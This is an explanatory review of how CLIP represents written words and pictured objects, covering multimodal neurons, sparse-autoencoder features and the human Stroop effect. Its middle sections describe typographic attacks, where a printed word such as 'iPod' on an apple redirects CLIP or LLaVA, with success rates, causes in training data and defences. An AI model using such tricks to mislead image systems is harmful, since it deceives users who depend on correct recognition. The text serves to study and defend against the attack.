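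The table shows some of the nearest neighbours of three words, and their neighbours in an older embedding from a program trained only on text.

| Word | Text-only embedding | CLIP's image-based embedding |
|---|---|---|
| France | Austria, Belgium, Germany, Italy | French, Francis, Paris, Les, Pairs |
| Jesus | God, Sati, Christ, Satan | Christ, God, Bible, Praise |
| Xbox | Amiga, Playstation, Msx, iPod | Gaming, Nintendo, Console, Box, Lightbox |

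In the text-only embedding, the neighbours of "France" are other countries, which can take its place in a sentence. In CLIP, its neighbours include words on the same topic, such as "Paris", and words with similar letters, such as "Francis". "Pairs" presumably appears because it looks like "Paris". The group also reports that "King" minus "Man" plus "Woman" gives "Queen" in some cases, if they first remove the neurons that respond to spelling. The image encoder therefore represents a word by both its meaning and the look of its letters.

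### Vision transformers

All of these neurons belong to CLIP's convolutional networks. Vision transformers also have neurons, which sit between the attention layers and process each image patch separately. In *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) applied feature visualisation to these neurons in CLIP and identified the ImageNet photographs that activated them most. One neuron responded to skeletons, zombies and bloody weapons, and another to loudspeakers, a record player and a performer. The researchers interpreted these as neurons for morbidity and music. They found no such themes in vision transformers trained only to classify images, whose neurons responded to single objects or common backgrounds. Their examples show that CLIP's transformers group pictures by topic, but they don't show whether the same neurons respond to written words.

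Later work found that CLIP's neurons are selective but usually respond to several subjects, often unrelated ones such as ships and cars. In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) measured what each neuron adds to the image embedding through the attention heads in later layers. A neuron's contribution was significant for fewer than 2 percent of images. The descriptions that best matched one neuron's contribution included a stretch limousine, a pinstriped suit and the folds of a bullmastiff's neck. These overlaps can make CLIP mislabel images. When the researchers generated pictures containing things that shared neurons with a wrong label, CLIP often chose that label.

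Gandelsman and colleagues found that many neurons in a CLIP transformer encode the same subject, so the others can compensate when one is disabled. A single neuron can also encode more than one subject.

Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, returned to convolutional networks. In these networks, an attention layer with many heads follows the last convolutional layer and combines its activations into the image embedding. Each neuron therefore affects the embedding through every head, and its effect can differ between heads. One neuron responded most to butterflies in general, but its contribution through head 21 was largest for pictures of clothing with butterflies on it.

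Bu and Gandelsman tested how much this matters by simplifying the network. Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 70.7 to 66.9 percent when they allowed each neuron to push the embedding in only one direction, but it did not fall when they allowed one direction for each pairing of a neuron with a head. Even these pairings often responded to more than one subject.

### Features found with sparse autoencoders

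Because neurons are so often polysemantic, researchers now tend to look for directions instead. Their main tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that they train on the activations of a larger one. It rewrites each list of activations x as a sum of directions from a long learned list:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each dᵢ is a direction, which researchers call a feature, and fᵢ is how active it is. The term b is the same for every input. Training reduces the error of the approximation while penalising activity, so that only a few of the fᵢ are above zero for any one input. There can be many more features than neurons, so separate subjects may get separate features.

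In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) extracted 24,576 features from one of CLIP's vision transformers. A feature for Brazil responded to views of Rio de Janeiro, the national flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana Beach, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentine flag. Another responded to car accidents, crashed planes and cartoons of crashes.

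Stevens and colleagues looked for equivalent features in DINOv2, a vision transformer that learns from images without any text. The closest match to the Brazil feature fired for Brazilian pictures, but the ImageNet pictures that activated it most were of lamps. They conclude, as Ghiasi and colleagues had, that learning from language leads to more abstract features. Their conclusion is plausible, but it depends on a few examples they chose by inspection, and CLIP and DINOv2 also differ in their training images.

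Sparse autoencoders can also show whether a picture and its caption activate the same feature when the image encoder processes the picture and the text encoder processes the caption. This is different from testing whether a neuron responds to writing in a picture, and the result depends partly on the autoencoder used. In *Same Concept, Different Directions*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) trained separate autoencoders on image and caption embeddings. In CLIP, they found an image feature and a text feature for baseball that tended to be active for the same image-caption pairs. The cosine similarity of the two directions was only 0.58, an angle of about 55 degrees. A single autoencoder for both kinds of embedding tends to represent directions that far apart as two features.

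*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) describes an autoencoder that picks its features differently and finds many more that respond to both images and captions, in CLIP and three other models. The number of shared features found therefore depends partly on the autoencoder.

### Models that generate text

In *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023), Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues found multimodal neurons in GPT-J, a language model trained only on text. They studied a system that joins GPT-J to BEIT, an image encoder trained only on images. The only part trained on both images and text was a single matrix that converts BEIT's output into input for GPT-J, whose weights stayed fixed.

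The researchers looked for neurons in GPT-J that contributed strongly to a word in the caption, then worked out which words each neuron made more likely. One neuron in layer 14 was active over the part of a picture that showed a horse, and it raised the probability of words such as "horses", "racing" and "ponies". Most of the top neurons were in layers 5 to 10 of the model's 28. Disabling up to 6,400 of them reduced the probability of the caption's main noun by 80 percent on average, while disabling the same number of random neurons in the same layers had little effect.

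When Schwettmann and colleagues replaced each of the matrix's output vectors with the nearest words in GPT-J's vocabulary, those words fitted the picture no better than the words nearest to random vectors. So the matrix had not simply translated pictures into words. The connection to meaning arose inside GPT-J, in neurons whose weights had never been trained on pictures. This shows that a neuron can link pictures to words without the joint training that CLIP had. But these neurons turn a picture into related words, whereas CLIP's Spider-Man neuron responds to a picture and to writing within a picture.

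In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on both text and images in LLaVA-Next, which has a CLIP encoder. The features for text and images were largely separate, though later layers shared more of them. The researchers also tried to change what the model reported about a picture by adding a direction to its internal representation. This worked when they computed the direction from pictures of two classes. For example, steering a photograph of hay bales towards "pizza" made the model describe a picnic. Directions computed from the words for the classes worked no better than random ones. At least in this model, the representations of the word "pizza" and a picture of a pizza are not interchangeable.

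*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports a more favourable result for a related model, LLaVA 1.5. For most of the ImageNet classes examined, some of the most active features were the same for text and images. The two results are compatible, because text and images can share active features even if a direction from one cannot replace a direction from the other.

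The best-known shared feature comes from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders, the largest with about 34 million features, on the model's activations for text only. One feature responded to both mentions and photographs of the Golden Gate Bridge, even though the training data included no activations from images. It fired more weakly for similar bridges and other San Francisco landmarks. CLIP's Trump neuron shows the same pattern of weaker responses, so such associations are not just a result of packing many subjects into a few thousand neurons.

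Anthropic's researchers have since found features that respond to both descriptions and drawings when the input is only text. Tarng, Goel and Kauvar (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, gave several Claude models faces made of keyboard characters and code that draws faces. In preliminary experiments, the same feature responded to the eyes in both kinds of face and to sentences about eyes in several languages. It responded to an "@" when earlier lines had drawn the top of a head, but not to an "@" on its own. In the drawing code, a small circle activated the feature only if a larger circle for the face came before it.

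## How does a written label override the pictured object?

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh and colleagues put false labels on several common objects, including the word "iPod" on an apple. Gizmodo noted that CLIP was more confident that the labelled apple was an iPod than it had been that the unlabelled one was an apple.

### The automatic test

A few photographs of labelled objects can't show how often the attack works, so the researchers automated it. A program printed a short text on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet's validation set, which is reserved for testing. The text appeared eight times on each picture, always in the same font and the same eight places. The attack succeeded if it changed CLIP's top answer to the category the researchers were aiming for. Without the added text, CLIP classified 74.2 percent of the pictures correctly.

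| Text | Target category | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| $$$ | piggy bank | 6.99% | 36.4% |

These rates are for linear probes, which learn ImageNet's categories from labelled photographs and never receive a category's name as text. The text encoder therefore can't be responsible for the errors. If writing "meow" on a picture of something else makes the probe answer "Siamese cat", the image encoder must already represent the word and the animal in partly similar ways. The probe could have learned to link "trash" with bins itself, since some ImageNet photographs of bins presumably have the word written on them, but few photographs of Siamese cats can have "meow" written on them.

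For one picture of a chihuahua, CLIP gave "Chihuahua" 17.5 percent before the attack and spread much of the rest over other small dogs. With "pizza" printed on the picture, it gave "pizza" 83.7 percent and "Chihuahua" 1.5 percent. "Pretzel", "broccoli" and "hot dog" also appeared among the top answers, so the word had raised the scores of other foods too. But "Chihuahua" still scored higher than every other breed, so the writing had changed CLIP's answer without removing the information about which dog was in the picture. "French Bulldog", for example, fell from 7.3 percent to 0.5 percent, less than half the score of "Chihuahua" both times.

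### Words chosen because they worked

The success rates in the table are for texts the researchers selected, not for a random sample of ordinary words. They found some of the texts by looking for neurons that respond strongly to particular writing, such as the finance neuron, which responds to both piggy banks and dollar signs. They found others, including "shark" and "pizza", by searching all the ImageNet category names for short ones that made effective attacks. With 1,000 pictures, the sampling error is about three percentage points either way, but testing more pictures would not correct for the choice of words.

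Dollar signs failed to fool CLIP almost two times out of three in the test on 1,000 pictures, but the published examples made the attack look more reliable. Vice's *Ultra sophisticated computer vision defeated by pen and paper* described how dollar signs had made CLIP classify a poodle, a chainsaw, some horse chestnuts and a vaulted ceiling as piggy banks, and reported that this happened every time.

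In *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP*, Azuma and Matsui (2023) tested one of CLIP's smaller vision transformers on ten image collections, using wrong category names that they had not chosen for their effect. The model's average accuracy fell from 61.6 percent on the clean pictures to 34.6 percent when a wrong name was printed on them. It averaged 46.8 percent on three sets of photographs of real objects with written tags. Materzyńska and colleagues had taken one of those sets, which has 180 photographs and uses 20 objects and eight different labels. In their own test on that set, CLIP identified the object correctly in 49.4 percent of the photographs.

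When added text lowers CLIP's accuracy, the model may be choosing the written label or some third answer. Azuma and Matsui added wrong names to ImageNet images, which reduced accuracy from 62.0 to 39.1 percent. Materzyńska and colleagues, using the same model, added random English words and nonsense strings, few of which can have named an ImageNet category, and accuracy fell by about as much, from 56.7 to 33.0 percent. The two groups worded the labels differently and may have printed the text differently, so the similarity could be partly coincidence. Still, it suggests that much of the loss on ImageNet comes from the presence of writing in general, which can cover part of the object or push the embedding towards an unrelated category.

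### A worked example

A simple model shows how a word can win while the object remains in the embedding. Suppose that the image embedding x is the sum of a part o that comes from the object and a part w that comes from the writing:

x = o + s·w

The number s is the strength of the writing, which might be higher for larger letters, for example. The vectors in this example are invented and have three positions instead of several hundred. The text embedding of "a photo of an apple" is a = (1, 0, 0), and that of "a photo of an iPod" is p = (0, 1, 0). The third position stands for everything in the picture that neither label matches.

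Let the object part be o = (0.27, 0.25, 0.93), which has a length of 1. Without any writing, the picture then has a cosine similarity of 0.27 to the apple label and 0.25 to the iPod label. Let the word part be w = (0.2, 0.4, 0.9), which matches "iPod" twice as well as "apple". If s is 0.25, the embedding becomes

x = (0.27 + 0.05, 0.25 + 0.10, 0.93 + 0.225) = (0.32, 0.35, 1.155)

Its length is about 1.249, so the similarities are 0.32/1.249 = 0.256 for the apple and 0.35/1.249 = 0.280 for the iPod. The next table gives results for several strengths. The last column uses softmax with the same factor of 100.

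| Strength of the writing (s) | Similarity to "apple" | Similarity to "iPod" | iPod's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.270 | 0.250 | 11.9% |
| 0.05 | 0.267 | 0.257 | 27.8% |
| 0.10 | 0.264 | 0.264 | 50.0% |
| 0.25 | 0.256 | 0.280 | 91.7% |

To find the point at which the word wins, we can ignore the length of x, because both similarities are divided by it. The iPod label wins when 0.25 + 0.4s is greater than 0.27 + 0.2s, which means when s is greater than 0.1. In general, the word wins when

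s > (o · a − o · p) / (w · p − w · a)

The numerator is the true label's lead in the picture without writing, and the denominator is how much better the writing matches the false label than the true one. In this example the lead is 0.02, so the writing can override the object at a tenth of the object's strength, without outweighing it in the embedding as a whole. The formula also implies that objects are easiest to override when their true label has a small lead.

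Treating the encoder's output as a sum of two parts is a reasonable first approximation, since Materzyńska and colleagues found that they could largely separate CLIP's spelling information from its other visual information with a linear projection of the embedding. The chihuahua's lead over the other dogs also fits this approximation. It is not exact, because the encoder's layers are not linear and the paper label hides some of the apple.

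### The choice of labels

The formula contains the two text embeddings, a and p, so the result depends on the candidate labels as well as the picture. If the user replaces "a photo of an iPod" with "a photo of a dog", CLIP will probably classify the same labelled apple as an apple, because the writing no longer closely matches any candidate label.

Noever and Noever (2021), in *Reading Isn't Believing*, tried many variations using ImageNet's thousand categories as the labels. When they wrote "bee" on an apple, CLIP labeled it "bee". It gave the same label when they wrote "beetle", which was not a separate category. They interpret this as CLIP choosing the nearest available concept. But "beetle" also begins with the letters of "bee", so we can't tell from this example whether CLIP matched the meaning or the spelling. A spelling match seems more likely in another case, where CLIP labeled the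 word "web", decorated with cobwebs, as "web site" instead of anything to do with spiders.

CLIP still answered "purse" when the word "bag" was written on a purse, but the full names of other categories, such as "sleeping bag", changed its answer. The researchers also wrote "alphabet" in letters filled with a picture of a spider's web, and CLIP answered "spider web". They took this to mean that CLIP had recognized the image and missed the word. But ImageNet has no "alphabet" category, so CLIP could not have answered "alphabet" even if it had read the word perfectly.

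The same problem affects their test of text size. A small "bike" on a Model T Ford lowered CLIP's confidence without changing its answer, while a larger "mountain bike" did change it, but "mountain bike" was also the exact name of a category. Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2026) give better evidence on size in *SCAM*, where accuracy fell as the note took up more of the picture. They gave each encoder only two labels, the object and the written word, so every error means the encoder chose the written word.

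Noever and Noever summed up CLIP's behaviour as "read first, look later". *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of the attack on household robots, credits the phrase to Goh and colleagues, but it does not appear in their paper, *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*. The phrase is also misleading, because CLIP's image encoder processes the letters and the object together in a single pass.

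Azuma and Matsui showed how much changing only the labels can affect CLIP's answers. They inserted one artificial word before the category name in every label and left the image encoder unchanged. They trained this word's embedding on pictures with wrong names printed on them, so that the altered label for "dog" would match a picture of a dog with "bird" written on it. A second part of the loss kept the answers for clean pictures close to the original ones.

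With the extra word, average accuracy rose from 34.6 to 44.2 percent on the pictures with printed names and from 46.8 to 64.5 percent on the photographs of tagged objects. Accuracy on clean pictures fell by less than one percentage point. The image embeddings were the same with or without the word, so they must have contained enough information to identify many of the objects that CLIP had misidentified with ordinary labels.

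The same word, without further training, also helped RegionCLIP, a system based on CLIP that finds and names objects in a scene. Printing a wrong name on each object reduced RegionCLIP's score on a standard test from 65.5 to 25.0 out of 100, and adding the word raised it to 41.0.

### Other adversarial attacks

Researchers had been fooling image classifiers for years before CLIP, usually with changes too small for a person to notice. To make a classifier label a bird as a car, a program calculates how a slight change to each pixel would affect the score for "car". It then changes every pixel a little in the direction that raises the score, and repeats. Each change is tiny, but the effects add up over thousands of pixels. The program needs the network's weights to calculate these directions exactly. It also has to make a new pattern for each picture, as *Attacks on multimodal models* (2024)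 points out, although some variants work across many pictures.

An adversarial patch is a printed sticker that works on different pictures and makes a classifier give a chosen label, such as "toaster", wherever someone puts it. People can see the patch, but its pattern means nothing to them, and a computer has to produce it. Goh and colleagues describe their best typographic attack, which succeeded 97 percent of the time, as competitive with published results for patches, though those results came from a different model.

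A typographic attack requires neither the network's weights nor a computer. The attacker only has to know that the model can recognize written words, and Goh and colleagues remark that a six-year-old could do it. A person can also read the label and predict which wrong answer it will produce. But the attack doesn't work on a classifier that hasn't learned to connect writing with things, whereas pixel noise works on many kinds of network.

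Stanislav Fort, a machine-learning researcher, argued within days of OpenAI's announcement that the label should not count as a traditional adversarial attack. In *Pixels still beat text* (2021), he pasted images of handwritten words onto pictures from CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories. CLIP classified 87.37 percent of the 10,000 test pictures correctly without a sticker, and all of them correctly when each sticker gave the right name. A true label therefore helps CLIP in the same way that a false one misleads it. Adversarial noise exploits a sensitivity to patterns that mean nothing to people, but a sticker provides information that a person could also read and use. CLIP errs by treating a name on the object as if it were the object's appearance.

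The correct stickers did not protect CLIP against noise. Fort could still change the answer to any other category with alterations that were hard to see, usually in fewer than 100 steps. In one example, a sticker reading "deer" made CLIP classify a bird as a deer, and noise then changed the answer to "car" with 98 percent confidence. Noise that left the sticker untouched worked almost as well, at 96 percent. When Fort confined the noise to the sticker, it often failed to change the answer, and CLIP could still partly read the word. This may mean noise disrupts CLIP's reading less than its recognition of objects, but Fort notes that the noise also had a much smaller area to cover on the sticker.

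## Why does CLIP treat a written name as evidence of the thing?

Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau suspected that CLIP's training data is the cause. Text on products, signs and labels often appears next to the thing it names, and a person who posts a photograph of a tin of peas will probably use the word "peas" in the caption, even if no peas are visible. Materzyńska and colleagues did not test this hypothesis, but other researchers have measured how often captions repeat the writing in web images, and have trained models on images without writing.

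### Writing and captions on the web

The largest count covers LAION-2B, the public collection of almost two billion image-text pairs used to train OpenCLIP. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* compares the captions with the output of a program that finds and reads text in images. The program found writing in 54.6 percent of the images. In 61 percent of those, or a third of the whole collection, the caption repeated at least one of the words exactly.

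The researchers also calculated what share of each caption's words appeared in the image. If a bottle's label reads "vintage" and the caption is "vintage red wine bottle", the share is 25 percent. The average over all pairs was 15.4 percent, or 30.5 percent when the researchers accepted near matches to allow for reading errors.

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *T-MARS*, sorted 500 LAION pairs by hand according to what connected the image to its caption.

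| What matches the caption | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| The picture, which contains no writing | 46.7% |
| The picture, but not the writing in it | 9.8% |
| Both the picture and the writing | 19.1% |
| Only the writing | 20.7% |
| Nothing | 3.7% |

In many of the pairs where only the writing matched the caption, the image was a book cover. Excluding pairs where nothing matched, the writing matched the caption in about four out of five images that contained writing.

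LAION used OpenAI's CLIP to filter its pairs, which probably inflates these figures, because CLIP gives high scores to captions that repeat the writing in the image. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* reports an average similarity of 0.299 when the repeated words were painted over, and 0.334 when the areas painted over were in positions copied from other images. With the softmax factor of 100 from the earlier examples, a difference of that size would change a caption's weight about thirtyfold.

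They also examined CC12M, a smaller collection of pairs selected by fixed rules rather than with CLIP. Writing appeared in 37.1 percent of its images, and on average 6.2 percent of a caption's words appeared in the image. Captions therefore repeat the writing in images even without CLIP's filter, though less often. Neither study examined the 400 million pairs that OpenAI used.

### Why reading lowers the loss

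In training, CLIP has to find the right caption among 32,768. Suppose it can narrow the choice to k captions, including the right one, but cannot distinguish between those k. If it gives each an equal share, the loss for that image is

ln(k)

With no information about the image, k is 32,768 and the loss is 10.4. Suppose the image is a book cover and one caption in 100 mentions a book. Recognising the book leaves about 330 candidates and a loss of 5.8. If only one caption in 10,000 contains the author's surname, reading the surname leaves about four candidates and a loss of about 1.5. These frequencies are invented, but names and titles are generally rarer than words for kinds of object, so they narrow the choice further. A book's appearance also rarely reveals who wrote it.

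CLIP models trained on ordinary web data match images to captions more easily when the images contain writing. In *Less is More*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), a group at Apple, trained such models and found that their loss was lower on ordinary batches than on batches without any images containing writing. Models trained only on images without writing had higher loss on the ordinary batches.

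### Training without writing

Cao and colleagues also tested whether writing in the training images makes a model vulnerable to the typographic attack. They started with 1.1 billion pairs, about 40 percent of which had writing in the image. They trained the same type of model for the same number of steps on four versions of the data. To attack the models, they added a wrong category name to each of 50,000 ImageNet test photographs, choosing names that OpenAI's CLIP was likely to confuse with the right ones.

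| Training data | Accuracy on clean photographs | Accuracy with a wrong name added |
|---|---|---|
| All 1.1 billion pairs | 68.7% | 35.7% |
| A random 0.7 billion | 68.2% | 35.7% |
| All 1.1 billion, with the writing blurred | 68.3% | 45.8% |
| The 0.7 billion without writing | 70.8% | 68.8% |

Adding the wrong name lowered accuracy by only two percentage points in the model trained on images without writing, compared with 33 points in the model trained on everything. The smaller amount of data does not explain the difference, because a model trained on a random sample of the same size did not show the same resistance. In a larger model, training on images without writing also raised accuracy under attack, from 41.5 to 74.6 percent.

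Blurring helped much less than removing the images, possibly because the program that detected writing sometimes missed part of it. If the program found one word on a poster but missed another, blurring left the second word legible, whereas removing the image eliminated both.

This experiment is strong evidence that CLIP learns the error from images with writing. But the filtering removed all writing, including writing that the captions did not repeat, so the experiment cannot show whether the repetition matters.

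*Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* separates the effect of writing in images from the effect of captions that repeat it. The researchers trained small models on sets of three million image-caption pairs. A ResNet-50 trained only on images whose writing was not repeated in the captions reached 19.3 percent accuracy on ImageNet, close to the 20.4 percent of one trained on a random sample. Accuracy fell to 3.1 percent when at least 30 percent of each caption's words appeared in the image, and to 1.2 percent when all of them did. Writing in the images therefore did little harm by itself, but the models learned little about what things look like when the captions repeated it. The study did not test typographic attacks. A decisive test would be to train a model on images whose captions don't repeat the writing and then attack it with false labels.

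Maini and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison. They started with 180,000 captioned ImageNet pictures and added different kinds of image-caption pairs. In some pairs, only the writing matched, because they had printed the caption on an unrelated picture. These pairs reduced accuracy about as much as mislabelled ones. When both the picture and the writing matched the caption, the pairs improved accuracy about as much as pairs without writing, so a printed name did not stop the model from learning the object's appearance.

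They used this result to choose better training data. Their method covers the writing in each image, measures the image's similarity to its caption again, and discards the lowest-scoring half of the pairs. On a pool of 64 million pairs, this raised a ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy from 26.3 to 32.5 percent. Removing every image whose writing overlapped with the caption raised accuracy only to 29.1 percent, because that also discards useful pictures of objects with their names on them.

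Training on images without writing makes a model worse at tasks that require reading. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* also reports results for BLIP, a model that can answer questions about images. On questions about text in photographs, BLIP scored 19.1 percent after training on images with writing and 13.7 percent after training on images without it. On ordinary questions, it scored 68.9 percent with writing and 71.2 percent without. Cao and colleagues accept the loss and recommend leaving reading to a separate program.

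Not every model of CLIP's type makes the error. *CLIPPO* (2022) describes a model that has no separate text encoder and receives its captions as images of text. When tested on Materzyńska and colleagues' photographs of labelled objects, it was largely unaffected by the labels, although one might expect its design to make it especially prone to confusing words with things. The same was true of the more conventional CLIP-type models that its developers trained for comparison, so matching images with captions is not enough to produce the error. The training data is a likely reason for the difference, and Westerhoff and colleagues have compared models that share an architecture but were trained on different datasets. More recently, *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) tries to correct models after training by suppressing the parts that process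 written text.

### Is "iPod" the right answer?

CLIP learned to pick the text that came with an image, not to name the objects in it. A picture of an apple with "iPod" written on it might well have a caption that mentions an iPod. On this argument, "iPod" is a correct answer to the task CLIP was trained on, and the mistake is treating the best caption as the name of the object.

The mathematics of the loss supports part of this. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network, the loss is lowest when the score for an image x and a text t is

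score(x, t) = ln( p(t | x) / p(t) ) + c

Here p(t | x) is the probability that text t accompanies image x, p(t) is the probability that t accompanies any image, and c is a constant. Suppose that an "iPod" caption is 1,000 times as common with images like the labelled apple as with images in general, and that an "apple" caption is 200 times as common. The "iPod" score is then higher by ln(5), which gives "iPod" a share of five sixths if those are the only two options, whether or not the image contains an iPod.

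But the training data must have included few apples labelled "iPod", so it did not establish how to caption one. CLIP had to extrapolate from images where the writing usually matched the object. Someone who posted a picture of the labelled apple would probably mention both the apple and the label, but the usual list of candidate captions includes none that mentions both.

Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions*, tested whether CLIP does better when some of the captions mention the printed word. They printed a random wrong category name on each of 500 ImageNet photographs. For a cat with "dog" printed on it, CLIP first had to choose between two captions, such as "an image of a cat" and "an image of a dog". The researchers then added two captions describing a cat with the word "dog" on it and a dog with the word "dog" on it. They report improvements of 30 and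 58 percent for two sizes of CLIP, but don't say whether these are percentage points or relative gains. They conclude that CLIP's image encoder is not at fault and extracts all the necessary information.

The formula for when a word overrides an object helps explain the improvement. The word "dog" in the picture raises the score of "an image of a dog" relative to "an image of a cat". Both of the new captions include that word, so its effect on their scores largely cancels out, and the difference between them depends mainly on the animal's appearance.

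The result does not show that CLIP can distinguish the animal from the word, because a system that only detected the topics "cat" and "dog" would also give the highest score to the caption that mentions both. A better test would add the caption "an image of a dog with the word 'cat' written on it", which mentions both but swaps their roles.

Cheng and colleagues also used Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image that most affect a particular score, in this case the match between the image and a caption. For captions about a cat, it highlighted the cat's face, and for captions about a dog, it highlighted the printed word. They describe this as the caption redirecting the image encoder's attention, which cannot be literally true because CLIP's image encoder never receives the caption.

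The captioning argument accounts well for Fort's finding that a correct label helps CLIP and a false one misleads it. It also explains why the result depends so heavily on which captions the user offers.

The argument doesn't explain as well why random words and nonsense strings lowered CLIP's accuracy in the test by Materzyńska and colleagues. A caption might repeat such a string, but that wouldn't account for CLIP choosing the wrong object category over the right one.

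OpenAI's attacks also worked on linear probes, and those errors are hard to excuse as good captioning because the probes' task was to name the object. CLIP's original task of matching images with captions can explain why its encoder represents the word and the object in similar ways, but it does not make the probes' answers correct.

### Asking for the object

The phrase "a photo of an apple" already seems to refer to the fruit and not to a written label, but CLIP learned such phrases from captions. Azuma and Matsui came closest to telling CLIP to ignore writing by adding an artificial word to the class labels, but this recovered only about a third of the accuracy lost to printed names.

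A generative model can be asked an explicit question. Cheng and colleagues gave LLaVA 1.5, which uses CLIP's image encoder, multiple-choice questions about objects, colours, counting and everyday knowledge. They then printed a wrong answer on each image.

| Task | Accuracy without added text | Accuracy with a wrong answer added |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising the object | 97.8% | 35.6% |
| Naming a colour | 89.5% | 59.5% |
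| Counting | 74.4% | 40.0% |
| Everyday reasoning | 88.3% | 45.7% |

These questions were about what the picture showed, so confusion between captioning and naming cannot explain the errors. LLaVA may sometimes have used the printed text as a clue, because that text was always one of the answer choices in the reasoning task.

More explicit instructions reduced the effect of the added text on LLaVA. With the original prompt, the text lowered average accuracy by 42.3 percentage points. The loss fell to 31.6 points when the prompt included an instruction to focus on visual features such as colours and shapes, and to 18.2 points when LLaVA also had to describe the image in detail and then look for anything it had missed before answering.

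## Do people make the same mistake?

Telling LLaVA to focus on the picture reduced its errors, but it still made many. People given a similar instruction in the laboratory rarely name the wrong thing, but a conflicting word slows them down. Psychologists have measured this delay since 1935.

### The Stroop effect

In *Studies of Interference in Serial Verbal Reactions*, Stroop (1935) asked 100 students to name colours aloud as quickly as they could. One sheet showed 100 solid squares. Another showed 100 colour words in conflicting ink, such as "red" in blue, and the students had to name the ink colour. They took 63.3 seconds on average for the squares and 110.3 seconds for the words, or 74 percent longer.

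The students were told to correct their mistakes. On the sheets with conflicting words, 59 percent of them left some errors uncorrected, and those students averaged 2.6 uncorrected errors per 200 responses. Across all the students, uncorrected errors made up less than 1 percent of responses, but they also made mistakes that they noticed and corrected.

The effect hardly works in reverse. When Stroop asked 70 students to read the words aloud and ignore the ink colours, conflicting colours added only 2.3 seconds per 100 words, which was too small to be reliable. He attributed the asymmetry to habit, since adults read words constantly but seldom name colours. In a third experiment, students who practised naming the ink colours for eight days cut their time by about a third.

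Goh and colleagues gave CLIP the same kind of test, using zero-shot classification to choose the ink colour. CLIP had a very high error rate when the word named a different colour. The researchers point out that CLIP, unlike a person, cannot slow down when a task is harder. It performs the same calculations for every image, so a conflict between word and colour can change its scores but not how long it takes to answer.

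### Words on pictures

Picture-word interference, in which people name a picture that has a word printed on it, is a closer human counterpart to the labelled apple. *Effects of transcranial magnetic stimulation over the left posterior superior temporal gyrus* gives typical figures from a preliminary test with healthy volunteers. The example words in this table are only illustrative.

| Word on a picture of a dog | Naming time | Errors |
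|---|---|---|
| The right name ("dog") | 724 ms | 0.2% |
| An unrelated word ("chair") | 844 ms | 2.9% |
| A word from the same category ("cat") | 869 ms | 4.8% |

*Distinct Patterns of Brain Activity Characterise Lexical Activation and Competition* reports the same order, with times of 831, 894 and 911 milliseconds and error rates of 0.3, 1.5 and 2.2 percent. In *Neural Oscillations in the Aging Brain Associated With Interference Control*, older adults are slower but show the same order, with times of 894, 1,000 and 1,054 milliseconds.

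A wrong word causes errors in people too, but only in a few percent of trials, even when they are trying to answer quickly. This figure may overstate how often people say the wrong name, because some researchers also count hesitations as errors. CLIP misidentified about half of the mislabelled objects that Materzyńska and colleagues photographed.

Starreveld and La Heij (2016), in *Picture-word interference is a Stroop effect*, tested whether colours and pictures produce the same kind of interference. Half of their 42 participants named four colours, and the other half named pictures of four mammals. The distractor was either the name of another colour or mammal in the set, or a row of Xs. When the distractor and the target appeared at the same time, a wrong name delayed colour naming by 61 milliseconds and picture naming by 72. Errors rose from 1.4 to 4.7 percent for colours and from 1.1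 to 4.4 percent for pictures. The two tasks did not differ reliably in naming times, in how the delay changed when the word came earlier or later, or in the effect of practice.

Much of the delay has little to do with how similar the word and picture are in meaning. Starreveld and La Heij describe an earlier experiment by La Heij in which people named six pictures, three of fruit and three of body parts. For a picture of a pear, the distracting word could be the name of another picture in the set ("cherry" or "nose"), a fruit or body part not in the set ("lemon" or "hand"), or a word from neither category ("door"). Comparing these conditions splits the total delay into four parts.

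| Property of the word | Comparison for the pear | Share of the delay |
|---|---|---|
| It is a real word | "door" with a row of Xs | 37% |
| It belongs to a category used in the task | "hand" with "door" | 29% |
| It is one of the answers used in the task | "cherry" and "nose" with "lemon" and "hand" | 20% |
| It belongs to the same category as the picture | "cherry" and "lemon" with "nose" and "hand" | 14% |

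The results in the middle two rows depend on what the person is trying to do. For example, the word "nose" interferes more with naming a pear if the person also has to name noses in the same session.

### Why a related word interferes more

The effect in the last row has attracted the most research, although it is small. In *What did we learn from forty years of research on semantic interference?*, Bürki, Elbuy and colleagues (2020) combined up to 105 experiments and estimated that a word from the same category slows naming by 21 milliseconds more than an unrelated word does (95 percent credible interval 18 to 24 milliseconds).

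One explanation is that words compete for selection. A picture of a dog activates the concept of a dog, and some of the activation spreads to related concepts such as "cat" and then to their names. If "cat" is also printed on the picture, the picture and the printed word both activate that name. The speaker can select "dog" only when it is sufficiently more active than its rivals, which takes longer if the printed word is "cat" than if it is "chair".

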